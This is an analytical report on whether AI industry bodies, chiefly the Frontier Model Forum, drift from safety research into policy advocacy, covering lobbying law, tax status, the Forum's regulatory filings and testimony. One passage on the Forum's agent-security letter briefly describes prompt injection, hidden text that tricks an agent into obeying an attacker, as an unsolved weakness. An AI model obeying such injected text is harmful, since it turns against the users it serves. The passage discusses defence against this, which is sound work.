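# How AI industry research bodies move into policy advocacy

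## Industry bodies in AI and their stated purposes

An industry body is any organisation that companies in one industry mainly fund or govern, whatever its stated purpose. Some AI industry bodies exist to lobby. Several of the best known have the stated purpose of funding safety research or agreeing on good practice, such as how to test a powerful model before release or what a hospital should check before it relies on a diagnostic tool. These are the Partnership on AI, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), the Frontier Model Forum and the AI Alliance.

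Officials consult AI industry bodies because the members know the technology. Some of these bodies also engage in policy advocacy, which means urging officials or the public to adopt, reject or change a policy. When a body that companies founded for AI safety research advises a government, it can be unclear whether it is acting as a research group, a lobby or both.

Four AI developers launched the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Its website lists technical reports and public comments (written submissions to officials) in the same menu of publications. The Forum also says there that it does not engage in lobbying, meaning contact with officials that a particular law defines and regulates as such. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) names six company representatives on its board, four of whom have job titles in policy or global affairs. This is weak evidence that the Forum is a lobby, since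 policy staff are also the people who usually negotiate agreements between companies, but it does mean that the people overseeing the research are mostly not researchers.

### Kinds of industry body

A research consortium is an industry body whose stated purpose is joint research or shared technical practice. The Frontier Model Forum is the clearest AI example. Its mandates are to identify best practices, advance the science of AI safety and help companies, governments and others share information. Most of its publications are briefs and reports on topics such as how to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

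Trade associations state openly that they exist to advance their members' common business interests. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta started, has had a trade association since 2025. Its membership page warns that regulation could block open-source AI (models that anyone may download and modify) and adds that "the other side is well-organized and well-funded". Dues fund policy work, and members who pay more have more say in it. Platinum members get a seat on the policy steering committee, and Gold members get a vote in electing it.

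A self-regulatory organisation sets rules for its members and can enforce them, with or without government oversight. The standard American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes rules for brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission and can fine or expel them. None of the four AI bodies has comparable power, but in October 2025 two senior US health officials accused CHAI of trying to act as a "quasi-regulatory" body, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, rejects the description.

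Companies share membership and control of the Partnership on AI with civil society. Its partners include Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union, the free-expression group Article 19 and UNICEF. Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* describes bylaws that require equal numbers of company and non-profit directors, and a rule that directors do not decide the outcome of individual projects. The Partnership is therefore a borderline case of an industry body. Equal seats limit the companies' control, but each company partner makes an annual contribution, and a large part of the budget could come from firms whose conduct the Partnership studies.

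Campaign groups and political action committees spend money to change laws or to elect and defeat candidates, and they do not claim to do research. Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* describes one of them, Leading the Future, as a $100 million effort to influence AI policy. That is more than thirty times what the Frontier Model Forum took in during its 2025 financial year. A company that only wanted to buy political influence could do so more directly than by funding a research consortium, which is some reason to take the consortium's stated purpose seriously. The reason is limited, because a consortium can offer technical authority that a campaign group cannot.

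Real bodies do not fit neatly into these categories. CHAI is a research consortium by its stated purpose, but its members include hospitals, professional societies and patient groups. In a presentation to Minnesota health officials, CHAI said that 75% of its members define themselves as "industry".

### What the two US tax categories allow

American non-profit bodies usually fall into one of two categories, named after paragraphs of the tax code. A 501(c)(3) is a charity or a research or educational group. Donors can usually deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, the body may not campaign for or against candidates at all, and lobbying may not form a "substantial part" of its activities (Political Law Briefing, 2026).

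There is no exact threshold for how much lobbying counts as substantial. The IRS, the US tax agency, weighs the facts of each case, including the time and money spent on lobbying. A body that lobbies too much can lose its tax exemption and owe tax on all its income. Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Under the Insubstantial Part Test* (2021) cites a 1950s court decision that gives a rough marker of 5% of an organisation's time and effort.

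A charity can avoid this vagueness by choosing a spending test. The scale in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* allows 20% of the first $500,000 that a charity spends on its exempt purpose and 15% of the next $500,000. The percentage keeps falling after that, and the allowance is capped at $1 million a year. The Partnership on AI spent about $8.4 million in 2024, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026). A charity of that size that chose this test could spend roughly half a million dollars a year on lobbying, enough for a small operation, without endangering its tax-exempt status.

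A 501(c)(6) is a business league, the category for trade associations and chambers of commerce. The IRS lets it do some campaigning and lobby without a set limit, as long as the lobbying serves its purpose. The drawbacks are mostly tax-related. A company can normally deduct its dues as a business expense, but not the share that pays for lobbying. The league must tell members how large that share is or, in some cases, pay a "proxy tax" on it.

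Under the IRS's *Life cycle of a business league (trade association)*, a league risks losing its tax exemption if it stops promoting the common business interest of people in its line of business. The Frontier Model Forum and CHAI are both 501(c)(6) bodies. They describe their aims as safety and responsible use, but their legal category presupposes that they also serve an industry. These aims can coincide, since safe products benefit an industry, but the tax category gives no reason to expect these bodies to put safety first when the aims conflict.

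A body's tax category is a poor guide to its daily work. A 501(c)(6) may lobby without limit but doesn't have to, so the Frontier Model Forum's statement that it does no lobbying is compatible with that status. A 501(c)(3) can also spend much of its time on policy. The Partnership on AI includes policy recommendations among the programme activities on its tax return, and its *Annual Report 2025* has a section on "Shaping Global Policy".

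One organisation can also use both forms, and so be both a laboratory and a lobby. In June 2025 the AI Alliance (2025) announced that it had incorporated as two non-profits, a 501(c)(3) laboratory for research and education and a 501(c)(6) association for technology and advocacy. Their accounts are legally separate, but the same IBM executive became a founding co-chair of both, alongside a representative of Meta.

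Tax-exempt bodies must report their political activities to the IRS on a public schedule. The names of large donors generally stay private, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*. Outsiders can therefore often find out how much a body spent on lobbying, but not who provided the money. This matters less for bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes its list of members and is funded by their fees.

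### Why rivals cooperate

The simplest reason for AI companies to form an industry body is to share the cost of safety research. Every developer of advanced models needs to know whether its model could help someone make a dangerous virus, and none gains much from owning the best test. The Frontier Model Forum supports the AI Safety Fund, a pool of about $12 million from the Forum's four founding companies and several philanthropists. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grantee, the biosecurity group SecureBio, built the Virology Capabilities Test, which any safety team can now use. Its 322 questions measure how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research.

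Shared tests and thresholds also make safety testing less of a competitive disadvantage. A company that stops to run a slow safety test loses time to rivals that skip it, but it loses less if they all agree to run it. This gives companies a reason to cooperate in the public interest, but also an equally good reason to agree on a test they can all pass easily.

If one developer's model causes a disaster, customers and legislators are unlikely to be angry only at that developer, so each firm has a reputational stake in the others' conduct. Membership in an industry body can also serve as a credential. The Frontier Model Forum requires applicants to show a track record of safety, so a firm can cite its admission as evidence of one. The weakness of this credential is that existing members, who are the applicant's competitors and potential allies, control admission and so decide what counts as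 a good record.

A shared reputation can harm members as well as protect them. Microsoft and Amazon left CHAI after the officials attacked it in 2025, Fierce Healthcare reported. An executive who had worked closely with CHAI later doubted whether such consortia offered members more reward than risk.

Antitrust law also makes cooperation between competitors legally risky. US courts treat some agreements, above all price fixing, as illegal *per se*, meaning the companies cannot defend them as reasonable. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the actual effects on competition. A private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the damage suffered. Engineers from rival firms who meet to compare notes on their products might well worry about whether they are breaking the law.

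Congress reduced that risk with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. According to a Department of Justice manual, Congress extended the law to joint production in 1993, renaming it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, and to standards organisations in 2004. The statute gives qualifying joint ventures three main protections. Courts must apply the rule of reason to a venture's research and may not condemn it *per se*. A venture that wins an antitrust suit may recover its legal fees. A venture that loses may owe only actual damages instead of triple damages. The first two protections apply automatically, but the Department of Justice says the limit on damages applies only after the venture has notified the department and the Federal Trade Commission.

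The Act's protection excludes agreements that set prices or divide up a market, according to FedLexGraph's *Chapter 69*. A joint test of whether models help with bioweapons clearly fits the Act's purpose. Much of the information that members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to exchange in March 2025 probably does too. That agreement covers vulnerabilities in their models, threats to them and capabilities of concern. A joint promise to delay new models until they pass a test would be a harder case, because delay limits what customers can buy.

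Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which the Supreme Court developed in two cases in the 1960s, competitors may generally petition the government together without antitrust liability, even when they seek a law that would hurt other firms. Companies that have created a lawful forum for research therefore face little additional antitrust risk if they also use it to agree on a message for legislators.

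### Four AI bodies compared

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 with more than 50 participants, as Weiss (2023) reported in *Fortune*. Campus Technology's *IBM and Meta Launch Global AI Alliance with Dozens of Partners* (2023) lists mostly technical objectives, such as benchmarks and open models, though one was to educate the public about AI, including its regulation. The Frontier Model Forum began in July 2023, when Anthropic (2023) and its three partners announced it. The revenue figures for CHAI and for the Forum's first year come from copies of their tax returns on the website Siviq.

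| Body | Founders | Stated purpose | Legal form | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI (2016) | Amazon, Apple, Facebook (now Meta), Google/DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft, with civil society groups and academics | Bring different sectors together so that AI benefits people and society | 501(c)(3) | Contributions from companies and philanthropies; revenue of $9.0 million in 2024 |
| Coalition for Health AI (2021) | Health systems including Duke, Mayo Clinic, Stanford and Johns Hopkins; Microsoft and Amazon were also founding members | Advance the responsible development, use and monitoring of AI in healthcare | 501(c)(6), formed in 2024 | Pledges from founding health systems and revenue-sharing with some start-ups; revenue of $2.6 million in 2024 |
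| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Advance the safety and security of the most capable AI models | 501(c)(6) | Fees from member firms; revenue of $2 million in financial year 2024 and $3 million in 2025 |
| AI Alliance (2023) | IBM and Meta, with more than 50 participants | Speed up open innovation in AI and build trusted frameworks for safety | 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(6), both since 2025 | Membership dues for the 501(c)(6); donations and members' resources, without a fee, for the 501(c)(3) |

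CHAI was founded in 2021, according to Fierce Healthcare, and launched in March 2022, according to Health IT Analytics' *Coalition for Health AI Releases Blueprint for Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*. It did not become an independent non-profit organisation until 2024.

These organisations are small by the standards of industry politics. In their 2024 accounts, the Partnership, CHAI and the Forum had combined revenue of about $13.6 million. The Association for Competitive Technology, a conventional technology trade association, had $15.5 million that year, according to ProPublica's *Association For Competitive Technology*. Revenue understates the AI bodies' resources, since member companies also contribute their experts' time.

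The memberships of these bodies overlap considerably. Meta helped found both the Partnership on AI and the AI Alliance, and it sits on the board of the Frontier Model Forum. Microsoft helped found the Partnership, the Forum and CHAI, though it has since left CHAI. A company that cannot get a position adopted in one body may pursue it through another, so a research consortium's silence on a bill is weak evidence of what its members are doing.

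Two fields of academic research are relevant to AI industry bodies. Research on trade associations examines why competing firms form them, how the associations are governed and what members gain. Research on corporate political activity examines how firms try to influence government, through lobbying, campaign money and coalitions, and whether this benefits them. Both fields partly cover a consortium that starts with laboratory benchmarks and later takes positions on bills.

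## What counts as policy advocacy: the case of the Frontier Model Forum

On the day the Frontier Model Forum launched in July 2023, a *Fortune* headline called it possibly "the first true A.I. lobby". Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who has written a book on lobbying, said that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can count as lobbying (Confino, 2023, *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*). The Forum says that it "does not engage in lobbying". Both statements can be true, because US law defines lobbying much more narrowly than Fagan does.

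### Lobbying law in Washington and Brussels

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, the main federal lobbying law in the United States, requires lobbyists, or the organisations that employ them, to register and to file quarterly public reports on the issues they worked on and the money involved. The Act's central term, "lobbying contact", means a spoken or written communication to a covered official, on behalf of a client or employer, about a bill, a federal rule, policy or programme, or a nomination that the Senate must confirm. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, everyone who works in the Executive Office of the President, and the most senior officials and political appointees in other agencies. Most career scientists at a government laboratory are not covered officials, so a company can discuss policy with them without making a lobbying contact.

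The Act also exempts several kinds of communication with covered officials. An organisation may respond to a request for public comment in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, if it sends the response to the official designated in the notice. It may also testify before a congressional committee, reply in writing to an official's request for specific information, and publish reports for a general audience. Much of this material is already public, so outsiders would learn little more from registration. The exemptions apply even when the organisation openly seeks a particular outcome.

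The law also exempts organisations whose lobbying falls below certain thresholds of time and money. An organisation that uses its own staff must register only if at least one employee makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20% of their working time on lobbying over a three-month period. The organisation must also spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter, a threshold that took effect in 2025. A policy director could therefore spend half a day a week meeting congressional staff without the organisation having to register.

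The European Union's Transparency Register, based on a 2021 agreement between the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission, covers activities that aim to influence EU policy, legislation or decisions. Examples in the agreement include taking part in consultations and hearings, organising events, writing position papers and commissioning research. The agreement exempts answers to an institution's direct and specific request for facts, data or expertise, but an open consultation does not count as such a request.

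The same letter can therefore count as lobbying in Brussels but not in Washington. In January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical guidance but does not regulate companies, asked in the Federal Register for comments on the security of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Forum replied in March with a three-page letter, which is not a lobbying contact under the US Act. If the Forum sent the same letter to an open European Commission consultation to shape EU guidance on agents, the EU register would cover it. The same difference applies to evidence given to a legislative hearing.

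The EU's wider definition comes with weaker enforcement. Dataharvest's *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025), a set of training slides for journalists, describes the register as voluntary, with weak sanctions and mostly self-declared data. Its example is MCC Brussels, a think tank that operated without registering and did not disclose its funders. However, the EU institutions require registration for some kinds of access, such as meetings with commissioners. US law covers fewer activities but carries fines and, for deliberate violations, prison terms.

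### Influence as information and as help

Researchers who study corporate political activity do not rely on these legal distinctions. In a 1999 article in the *Academy of Management Review*, Amy Hillman and Michael Hitt sorted firms' political activity into three strategies. With an information strategy, a firm gives policymakers facts and arguments through lobbying, technical reports, commissioned research or expert testimony. With a financial incentive strategy, it offers them things of material value, such as campaign contributions or paid travel. With a constituency-building strategy, it tries to get voters to put pressure on policymakers, by mobilising employees and customers or by advertising. Hillman and Hitt also distinguished firms that act alone from firms that act together through an association.

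Everything the Forum is known to produce for officials fits the information strategy, which its members pursue collectively. This classification is not necessarily a criticism, because the strategy includes accurate technical advice as well as misleading propaganda. It also covers a company's expert witness, whether or not the company needs anything from the committee. But the classification does show that an organization can have a political strategy without making donations or buying advertising.

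In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, a 2006 article in the *American Political Science Review*, Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argue that lobbyists gain influence by giving legislators research, drafting and political intelligence. Legislators have more goals than time, and this help lets them work on a goal they already share with the lobbyist. Hall and Deardorff compare it to a matching grant, because legislators must put in some effort of their own to benefit. Older theories treated lobbying as buying votes or trying to change legislators' minds.

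A simple example shows how the grant works. Suppose an official has 40 hours a week for two issues, AI testing and privacy, and gives 20 to each. Let *A* and *B* stand for progress on the two issues, measured in hours of unaided work, so the official can choose any combination in which *A* + *B* = 40. An industry body then supplies data and draft text on AI testing, which doubles what the official achieves per hour on that issue. The limit becomes *A*/2 + *B* = 40. If the official keeps dividing the week equally, progress on AI testing doubles to 40 while progress on privacy stays at 20. The official might instead move more hours to AI testing, since each hour there now achieves more, or use the help to free some time for privacy.

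In this example, the official has done more work on a goal they already had, and the industry body has chosen which goal. Nobody has changed their mind or received money. The model predicts that lobbyists will concentrate on their allies, since an opponent would not use the help. The danger here comes from unequal resources. If only one interest can afford to supply expert labour, officials will make more progress on the goals they share with that interest than on their other goals.

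Hall and Deardorff wrote about legislators, but their argument also applies to agencies that have to write guidance on a technology they did not build. Fagan made a related point in 2023 when he told Confino that regulators will always know less about an AI system than the company that trained it. He put the burden of preventing undue influence on policymakers because they hold the power to decide.

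### A scale for policy advocacy

Legal definitions differ between countries, and the academic definitions include almost any contact with government. A scale based on what a body visibly does is more useful for comparing bodies and for following one body over time.

| Level | What the body does | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No policy work | Publications and events for engineers and researchers only |
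| 1 | Answers official requests for comment | Letters on an agency's public docket, the file of comments it has received |
| 2 | Takes unprompted positions on particular bills or rules | Statements, open letters or papers that support or oppose a named measure |
| 3 | Pays for lobbying or campaigns | Lobbying registrations, political advertising or donations |

The levels measure how actively a body tries to affect policy, not how much it influences policy. A level 1 letter that supplies the text of a future standard may matter more than a level 2 statement that legislators ignore.

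### The Forum's five filings

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists 30 documents up to the end of July 2026: 18 issue briefs, five technical reports, one research update, five public comments and one piece of congressional testimony. The Forum addressed the comments and testimony, a fifth of the total, directly to officials. It made its first public comment more than a year after its launch and has commented steadily since, with two comments in 2024, two in 2025 and one in the first seven months of 2026.

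In September 2024, the Frontier Model Forum wrote to the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, about draft guidance for developers whose powerful models could be misused to help with attacks (Frontier Model Forum, 2024). It praised the draft's attention to security and asked for the guidance to endorse "marginal risk" explicitly, say what kind of outside expertise developers should consult, warn more clearly about the dangers of publishing test details, and distinguish models from the systems that companies build around them.

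Marginal risk is the extra help a model gives an attacker beyond what search engines and other available tools already provide. This is a reasonable measure, and the draft already told developers to make the comparison. The measure can also favour developers, because a dangerous model looks less risky once a rival has released a similar one. The Forum acknowledged that absolute risk may be a better measure for problems such as bias.

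In its advice on transparency, the Forum suggested publishing some test questions and withholding the rest. Publishing all of them could help attackers, and the questions could leak into the training data of later models and ruin the test. But outsiders need details to check a company's results, and partial publication would let them check part of the test.

**December 2024, on chemical and biological models.** The institute had asked about specialised AI tools for chemistry and biology. Nearly every request in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024) was for research, including studies of how general-purpose chatbots might help people use the specialised tools. The Forum also wanted researchers to find out whether leading models contain information about where laboratories store pathogens and how to evade controls on restricted substances. The results could embarrass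 the Forum's members, and this is the hardest of the five filings to explain as self-interest.

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum sent a filing to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting ideas for the new Trump administration's AI Action Plan. *FMF Response* (2025) contains the broadest requests of the five filings. The Forum asked the government to invest in the science of measuring AI systems, to work more closely with foreign bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and to support testing for national security risks, including test facilities at national laboratories. It also favoured programmes for voluntary testing by government experts before and after a model's release.

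The response does not mention copyright, state AI laws or legal liability, all of which matter commercially to the Forum's members. The government testing that the Forum requested would also expose members' products to outside experts, but this oversight would be voluntary, so a company could decline it.

The Forum also changed how it described itself. In both 2024 letters it said it existed to advance the "safe" development of frontier AI, but in its letter to the Trump White House it wrote "secure". It returned to "safe" in its next filing and to "secure" in the one after that. It is normal to choose words carefully when writing to a new administration, so the change is weak evidence of political purpose, but it shows that the letters' drafters think about more than technical content.

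In September 2025, NIST was preparing an early draft of a standard for testing and evaluating AI, which standards organisations would develop further. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) argued that general-purpose AI needs its own guidance. It compared general-purpose AI with a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, which has one task and well-understood ways to fail, whereas nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model might do. The Forum recommended an appendix on general-purpose AI that would draw on its own technical reports "and similar emerging practices", and urged NIST to submit the draft to the international committee that writes AI standards.

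The technical argument is sound, but the members also had more at stake in this filing than in any other. The four reports describe how to implement frontier AI frameworks, which are developers' written plans for testing their most capable models and responding to danger. Versions of these plans are becoming law, and a standard that drew on the Forum's reports would give official status to practices the members had agreed among themselves.

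In March 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, about four kinds of risk from AI agents: agents that take harmful actions, agents that leak private data, attackers who corrupt a model during training, and companies that set agents up insecurely. The Forum described prompt injection, in which hidden text on a web page or in a document tricks an agent into following an attacker's instructions, as an unsolved weakness and one of the industry's biggest challenges. It asked for research and guidance on questions such as which tools agents should be able to use, how several agents can interact safely, and how to test agents repeatably.

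All five filings answered an official invitation, and four went to NIST. The Forum therefore stood at level 1 of the advocacy scale throughout this period. In Hall and Deardorff's terms, it was supplying expert labour to officials who already wanted to write technical guidance and preferred voluntary guidance to binding rules.

### What trade associations asked for on the same docket

The docket on AI agents allows a direct comparison between the Frontier Model Forum and ordinary trade associations, which answered the same questions in the same month. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) summarised the filings in *Securing AI Agent Systems* for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. More than 80 organisations and individuals submitted substantive comments. The trade associations, among them TechNet, the Consumer Technology Association and the software industry's BSA, urged NIST to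 keep its guidance voluntary, risk-based and free of detailed prescriptions. Their economic arguments included a forecast that AI agents could bring in $450 billion to $650 billion a year by 2030.

In its letter, the Forum thanked CAISI for developing voluntary guidelines and then discussed the technical problems. It included no revenue forecast and did not ask for light regulation. Wallsten and Oh Lam group the Forum with security companies such as CrowdStrike, which argued that developers need at least one fixed control outside the model, since the model itself may be tricked. An example would be software that blocks an agent from sending data to an unknown address, regardless of the model's output. That position would take developers some effort to follow, and it amounts to an admission that they cannot make their models safe through training alone.

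This difference is good evidence that the Forum does not behave like a trade association on a docket, but its members did not need it to, because Google, Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all filed their own comments. Amazon and Microsoft joined the most common position on the docket, that NIST should extend its existing frameworks and not build a new one. Because members made such requests themselves, the Forum could confine itself to security and keep its reputation for technical advice.

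Wallsten and Oh Lam also give a reason to take technical comments seriously as policy, which is that voluntary NIST guidance can become hard to ignore. Courts tend to use published NIST standards to decide whether a company was negligent, and government buyers and insurers may require them. Wallsten and Oh Lam do not think capture by a single firm is a major concern on this docket, because the filers came from many parts of the industry. This reasoning applies less well to guidance on frontier models alone, because the Forum's six members include the leading US developers.

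### Testimony and advice outside a docket

On 12 May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief on how AI companies should share information about risks and report incidents to governments. The Forum listed it among its issue briefs, not its public comments. In the brief, the Forum argues that these are distinct tools, and that confusing them could produce schemes too broad to act on or too narrow for real oversight. Two days later, the Forum had slides with the same title at a NIST workshop, including a section on its own information-sharing scheme.

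Incident reporting is an active area of regulation, and California already requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents. The brief therefore advises governments on how to design a duty that falls on the Forum's members. This comes close to level 2 of the scale, but the brief covers the general design of reporting schemes and takes no position on a particular bill or rule.

The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, went somewhat further on 4 June 2026, when he testified to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity. He told the members that his comments would "refrain from advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures" (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*), and a footnote adds that the Forum has a policy against lobbying. Most of the testimony is consistent with that promise. He explained that the hacking abilities of new models continued a trend of several years, described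 the danger to small water and energy operators, and noted that the best models were close to exhausting many public tests of hacking skill.

Other parts of the testimony are ordinary policy recommendations. Meserole advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information, one of which the Forum runs, rather than create entirely new ones. He asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. He also wanted clarity about when the public could obtain sensitive information that companies voluntarily give to agencies.

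Meserole warned about "adversarial distillation," in which a company trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers, copying its abilities without its safeguards. He said that efforts to protect critical infrastructure would be ineffective unless the country also dealt with this practice. The security argument is plausible, since attackers could use the copied model freely. But the warning also bears on the members' commercial interests, because distillation lets foreign competitors catch up cheaply with the companies that pay the Forum's fees.

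None of this was lobbying under US law, because the Act exempts testimony. The remarks also did not endorse or oppose a named bill, so they fall outside a strict reading of level 2. But advice against new institutions is a position on a choice Congress could make, and a reader who saw only that passage would consider it advocacy.

The subcommittee also heard directly from Google, a member firm. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) lists a Google vice president as the first witness, followed by Meserole. Committees choose their witnesses and use the testimony for their own ends. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026) presented the hearing as support for American leadership in developing and deploying frontier models, a more political message than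 that of Meserole's written testimony.

### Money, grants and the board

The Frontier Model Forum had revenue of $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, too little to run a conventional lobbying campaign of any size. It spent 55% of its budget on programmes in 2024 and 61% in 2025, and most of the rest on administration. It does not say how much of the programme money supported work for officials.

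Member firms spend far more on their own efforts to influence policy. Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Anthropic's spending rose to nearly $2 million in the second quarter, and its lobbying covered AI safety standards, among other subjects, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Anthropic spent more on lobbying in those six months than the Forum took in during its 2025 financial year. Their lobbying spending puts Anthropic and OpenAI at level 3 of the scale, two levels above the Forum, which they fund.

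The Forum's tax return is a limited check on its claim that it does not lobby. The copy on Siviq covers July 2023 to June 2024. On the form, business leagues report whether they made only in-house lobbying expenditures of $2,000 or less, and the Forum answered yes. That answer is consistent with no lobbying and rules out more than a trivial amount. But the period ended before the Forum sent its first public comment, so the return does not show whether it lobbied later.

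Official registers cannot settle the question either. The US database lists only organisations that cross the legal thresholds, and a body that limits itself to dockets, testimony, publications and talks with career scientists never has to appear there, however much of this work it does. An entry in the EU register would show that a body had declared an interest in EU policy, but a missing entry would show little, since Dataharvest describes enforcement as weak.

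Research grants are the largest sum connected with the Forum. The two rounds of its AI Safety Fund total about $9.2 million, three times the Forum's 2025 revenue. The Forum's first tax return shows no grants because a separate non-profit, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund then. The Forum took over managing the fund after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it would close.

The grants are strong evidence that the Forum's research purpose is real. One grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts to test whether models would help someone make a bacterial weapon. The grants also fit the subsidy model. The Forum says the virology test it funded is available to regulators, who can use it without paying to develop their own. This gives officials a useful tool, but it also makes them more likely to measure the risks that the Forum's funders chose to study.

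The board, where policy and global affairs staff hold four of the six seats, is the feature that fits least well with a purely scientific purpose. Each voting member appoints one director, and the *Annual Report* gives their job titles:

| Company | Director | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
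| Google DeepMind | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

The Forum's directors gave it about one hour a week in its first year, according to its tax return, so the staff and the members' technical experts must do most of the work. Testing whether a board with so little involvement predicts a move into advocacy would require comparing many bodies.

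No outsider appears to share that authority. When the Forum launched, it said it would set up an advisory board, according to Confino, but its current description of its governance mentions only an operating board of member representatives. Its first tax return counted four of the five voting directors as independent. On that form, "independent" means having no significant pay from, or business dealings with, the organisation itself, so a director who works for a member company can qualify.

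### Technical advice or undisclosed influence

People who see the Forum as a technical adviser can point out that officials asked for its help. Agencies published questions, and the Forum answered them in public letters that anyone can rebut. It asked for more testing of its members' products and for research that could reveal dangers in them. It admitted that prompt injection remains unsolved. It wrote about security on a docket where trade associations argued for light rules. Agencies would write worse guidance if they refused company-funded letters, since much of the relevant knowledge exists only inside these companies.

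This account also explains why the members keep the Forum out of other political work. They already have lobbyists, and three of them have planned a separate body for setting rules. In September 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report by *The Information* that the companies hoped to launch a self-regulatory organisation by early 2027, modelled on the one that oversees US brokerage firms. The members would have less need for a new body if they saw the Forum as their main way to shape regulation.

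The opposing case can be made even if everyone at the Forum is sincere. Six competitors privately agree on terms, tests and thresholds, and officials receive the result as expert consensus, without learning what one member proposed and another refused. The officials are short of time and share the general aim, so they adopt much of the vocabulary, and later guidance starts from the industry's definition of the problem. A legislator who wants a different approach, such as a legal duty to submit models for testing, has no equally well-funded group of engineers to work out the details.

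Most of the work behind this influence is out of public view. The letters are public, but lobbying disclosures don't include the time that member companies' experts spend on the Forum's reports or the staff's conversations with officials at workshops. The Forum has also belonged to NIST's consortium on AI safety since February 2024, which gives it regular contact with the officials who later ask for comments.

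The 2024 filings, especially the request for research on biological risks, better support the first account. The September 2025 filing supports the second, since the Forum asked NIST to draw on its members' agreed practices for a standard that it hoped would become international. The June 2026 testimony also supports the second, because Meserole advised Congress against creating alternatives to channels such as the Forum's own. The March 2026 letter on agents is the best single piece of evidence for the Forum's restraint, although the members' separate filings weaken it.

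The Forum remains at level 1 on the advocacy scale, though the brief and testimony of May and June 2026 bring it close to level 2. Its statement that it does not lobby is credible as a claim about US law. But the law exempts most of the ways a technical body can influence policy, so the statement should not reassure an official who wants to know whether the Forum's advice serves its members.

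## What counts as drift: the AI Alliance and the Partnership on AI

The advocacy scale records where an industry body stands at one moment, while drift is how its work has changed over time. An organisation that has lobbied since its first month can be at level 3 without having drifted, while one that began with laboratory benchmarks and now campaigns against bills has probably drifted a long way. The difference matters to officials, who often trust a body because of its founding purpose and may not notice when its work changes.

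Drift here means a lasting change in what a body does that takes it both away from its founding purpose and up the advocacy scale. A research body that turns into a consultancy hasn't drifted in this sense, because it hasn't become an advocate. Nor has a trade association that hires its first lobbyist, because it is still serving its founding purpose.

### Mission drift in management research

The term "mission drift" appears most often in studies of social enterprises, which try to solve social problems by commercial means. The usual example is microfinance, which provides very small loans to poor people. In 2011 Muhammad Yunus, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work in the field, accused several lenders of drifting towards profit. Researchers have used loan size to look for this drift, since a lender that makes larger loans has probably started to serve richer customers.

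In 2019 the management scholars Grimes, Williams and Zhao extended the idea to organisations of every kind in *Anchors Aweigh*. They define drift as a gap that outsiders perceive between an organisation's actions and its image, meaning what outsiders take to be central and distinctive about it. *Beyond hybridity*, their reply to critics, describes the gap as one between actions and identity. In both versions, drift depends on somebody perceiving it.

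Grimes and colleagues explain drift as a sequence that begins when the values of an organisation's funders, its staff and society compete for its members' attention. Some members then act in ways that break with the organisation's past. Leaders may or may not coordinate these actions, which can affect the organisation's core (whom it serves and how it attracts resources) or only its periphery. Outsiders notice and ask whether the organisation is still authentic and whether it is responding sensibly to a changing world, so a drifting organisation may look both less authentic and better adapted. For a research consortium, one letter to an agency is a peripheral change, while asking members for dues that pay for policy work is a change at the core.

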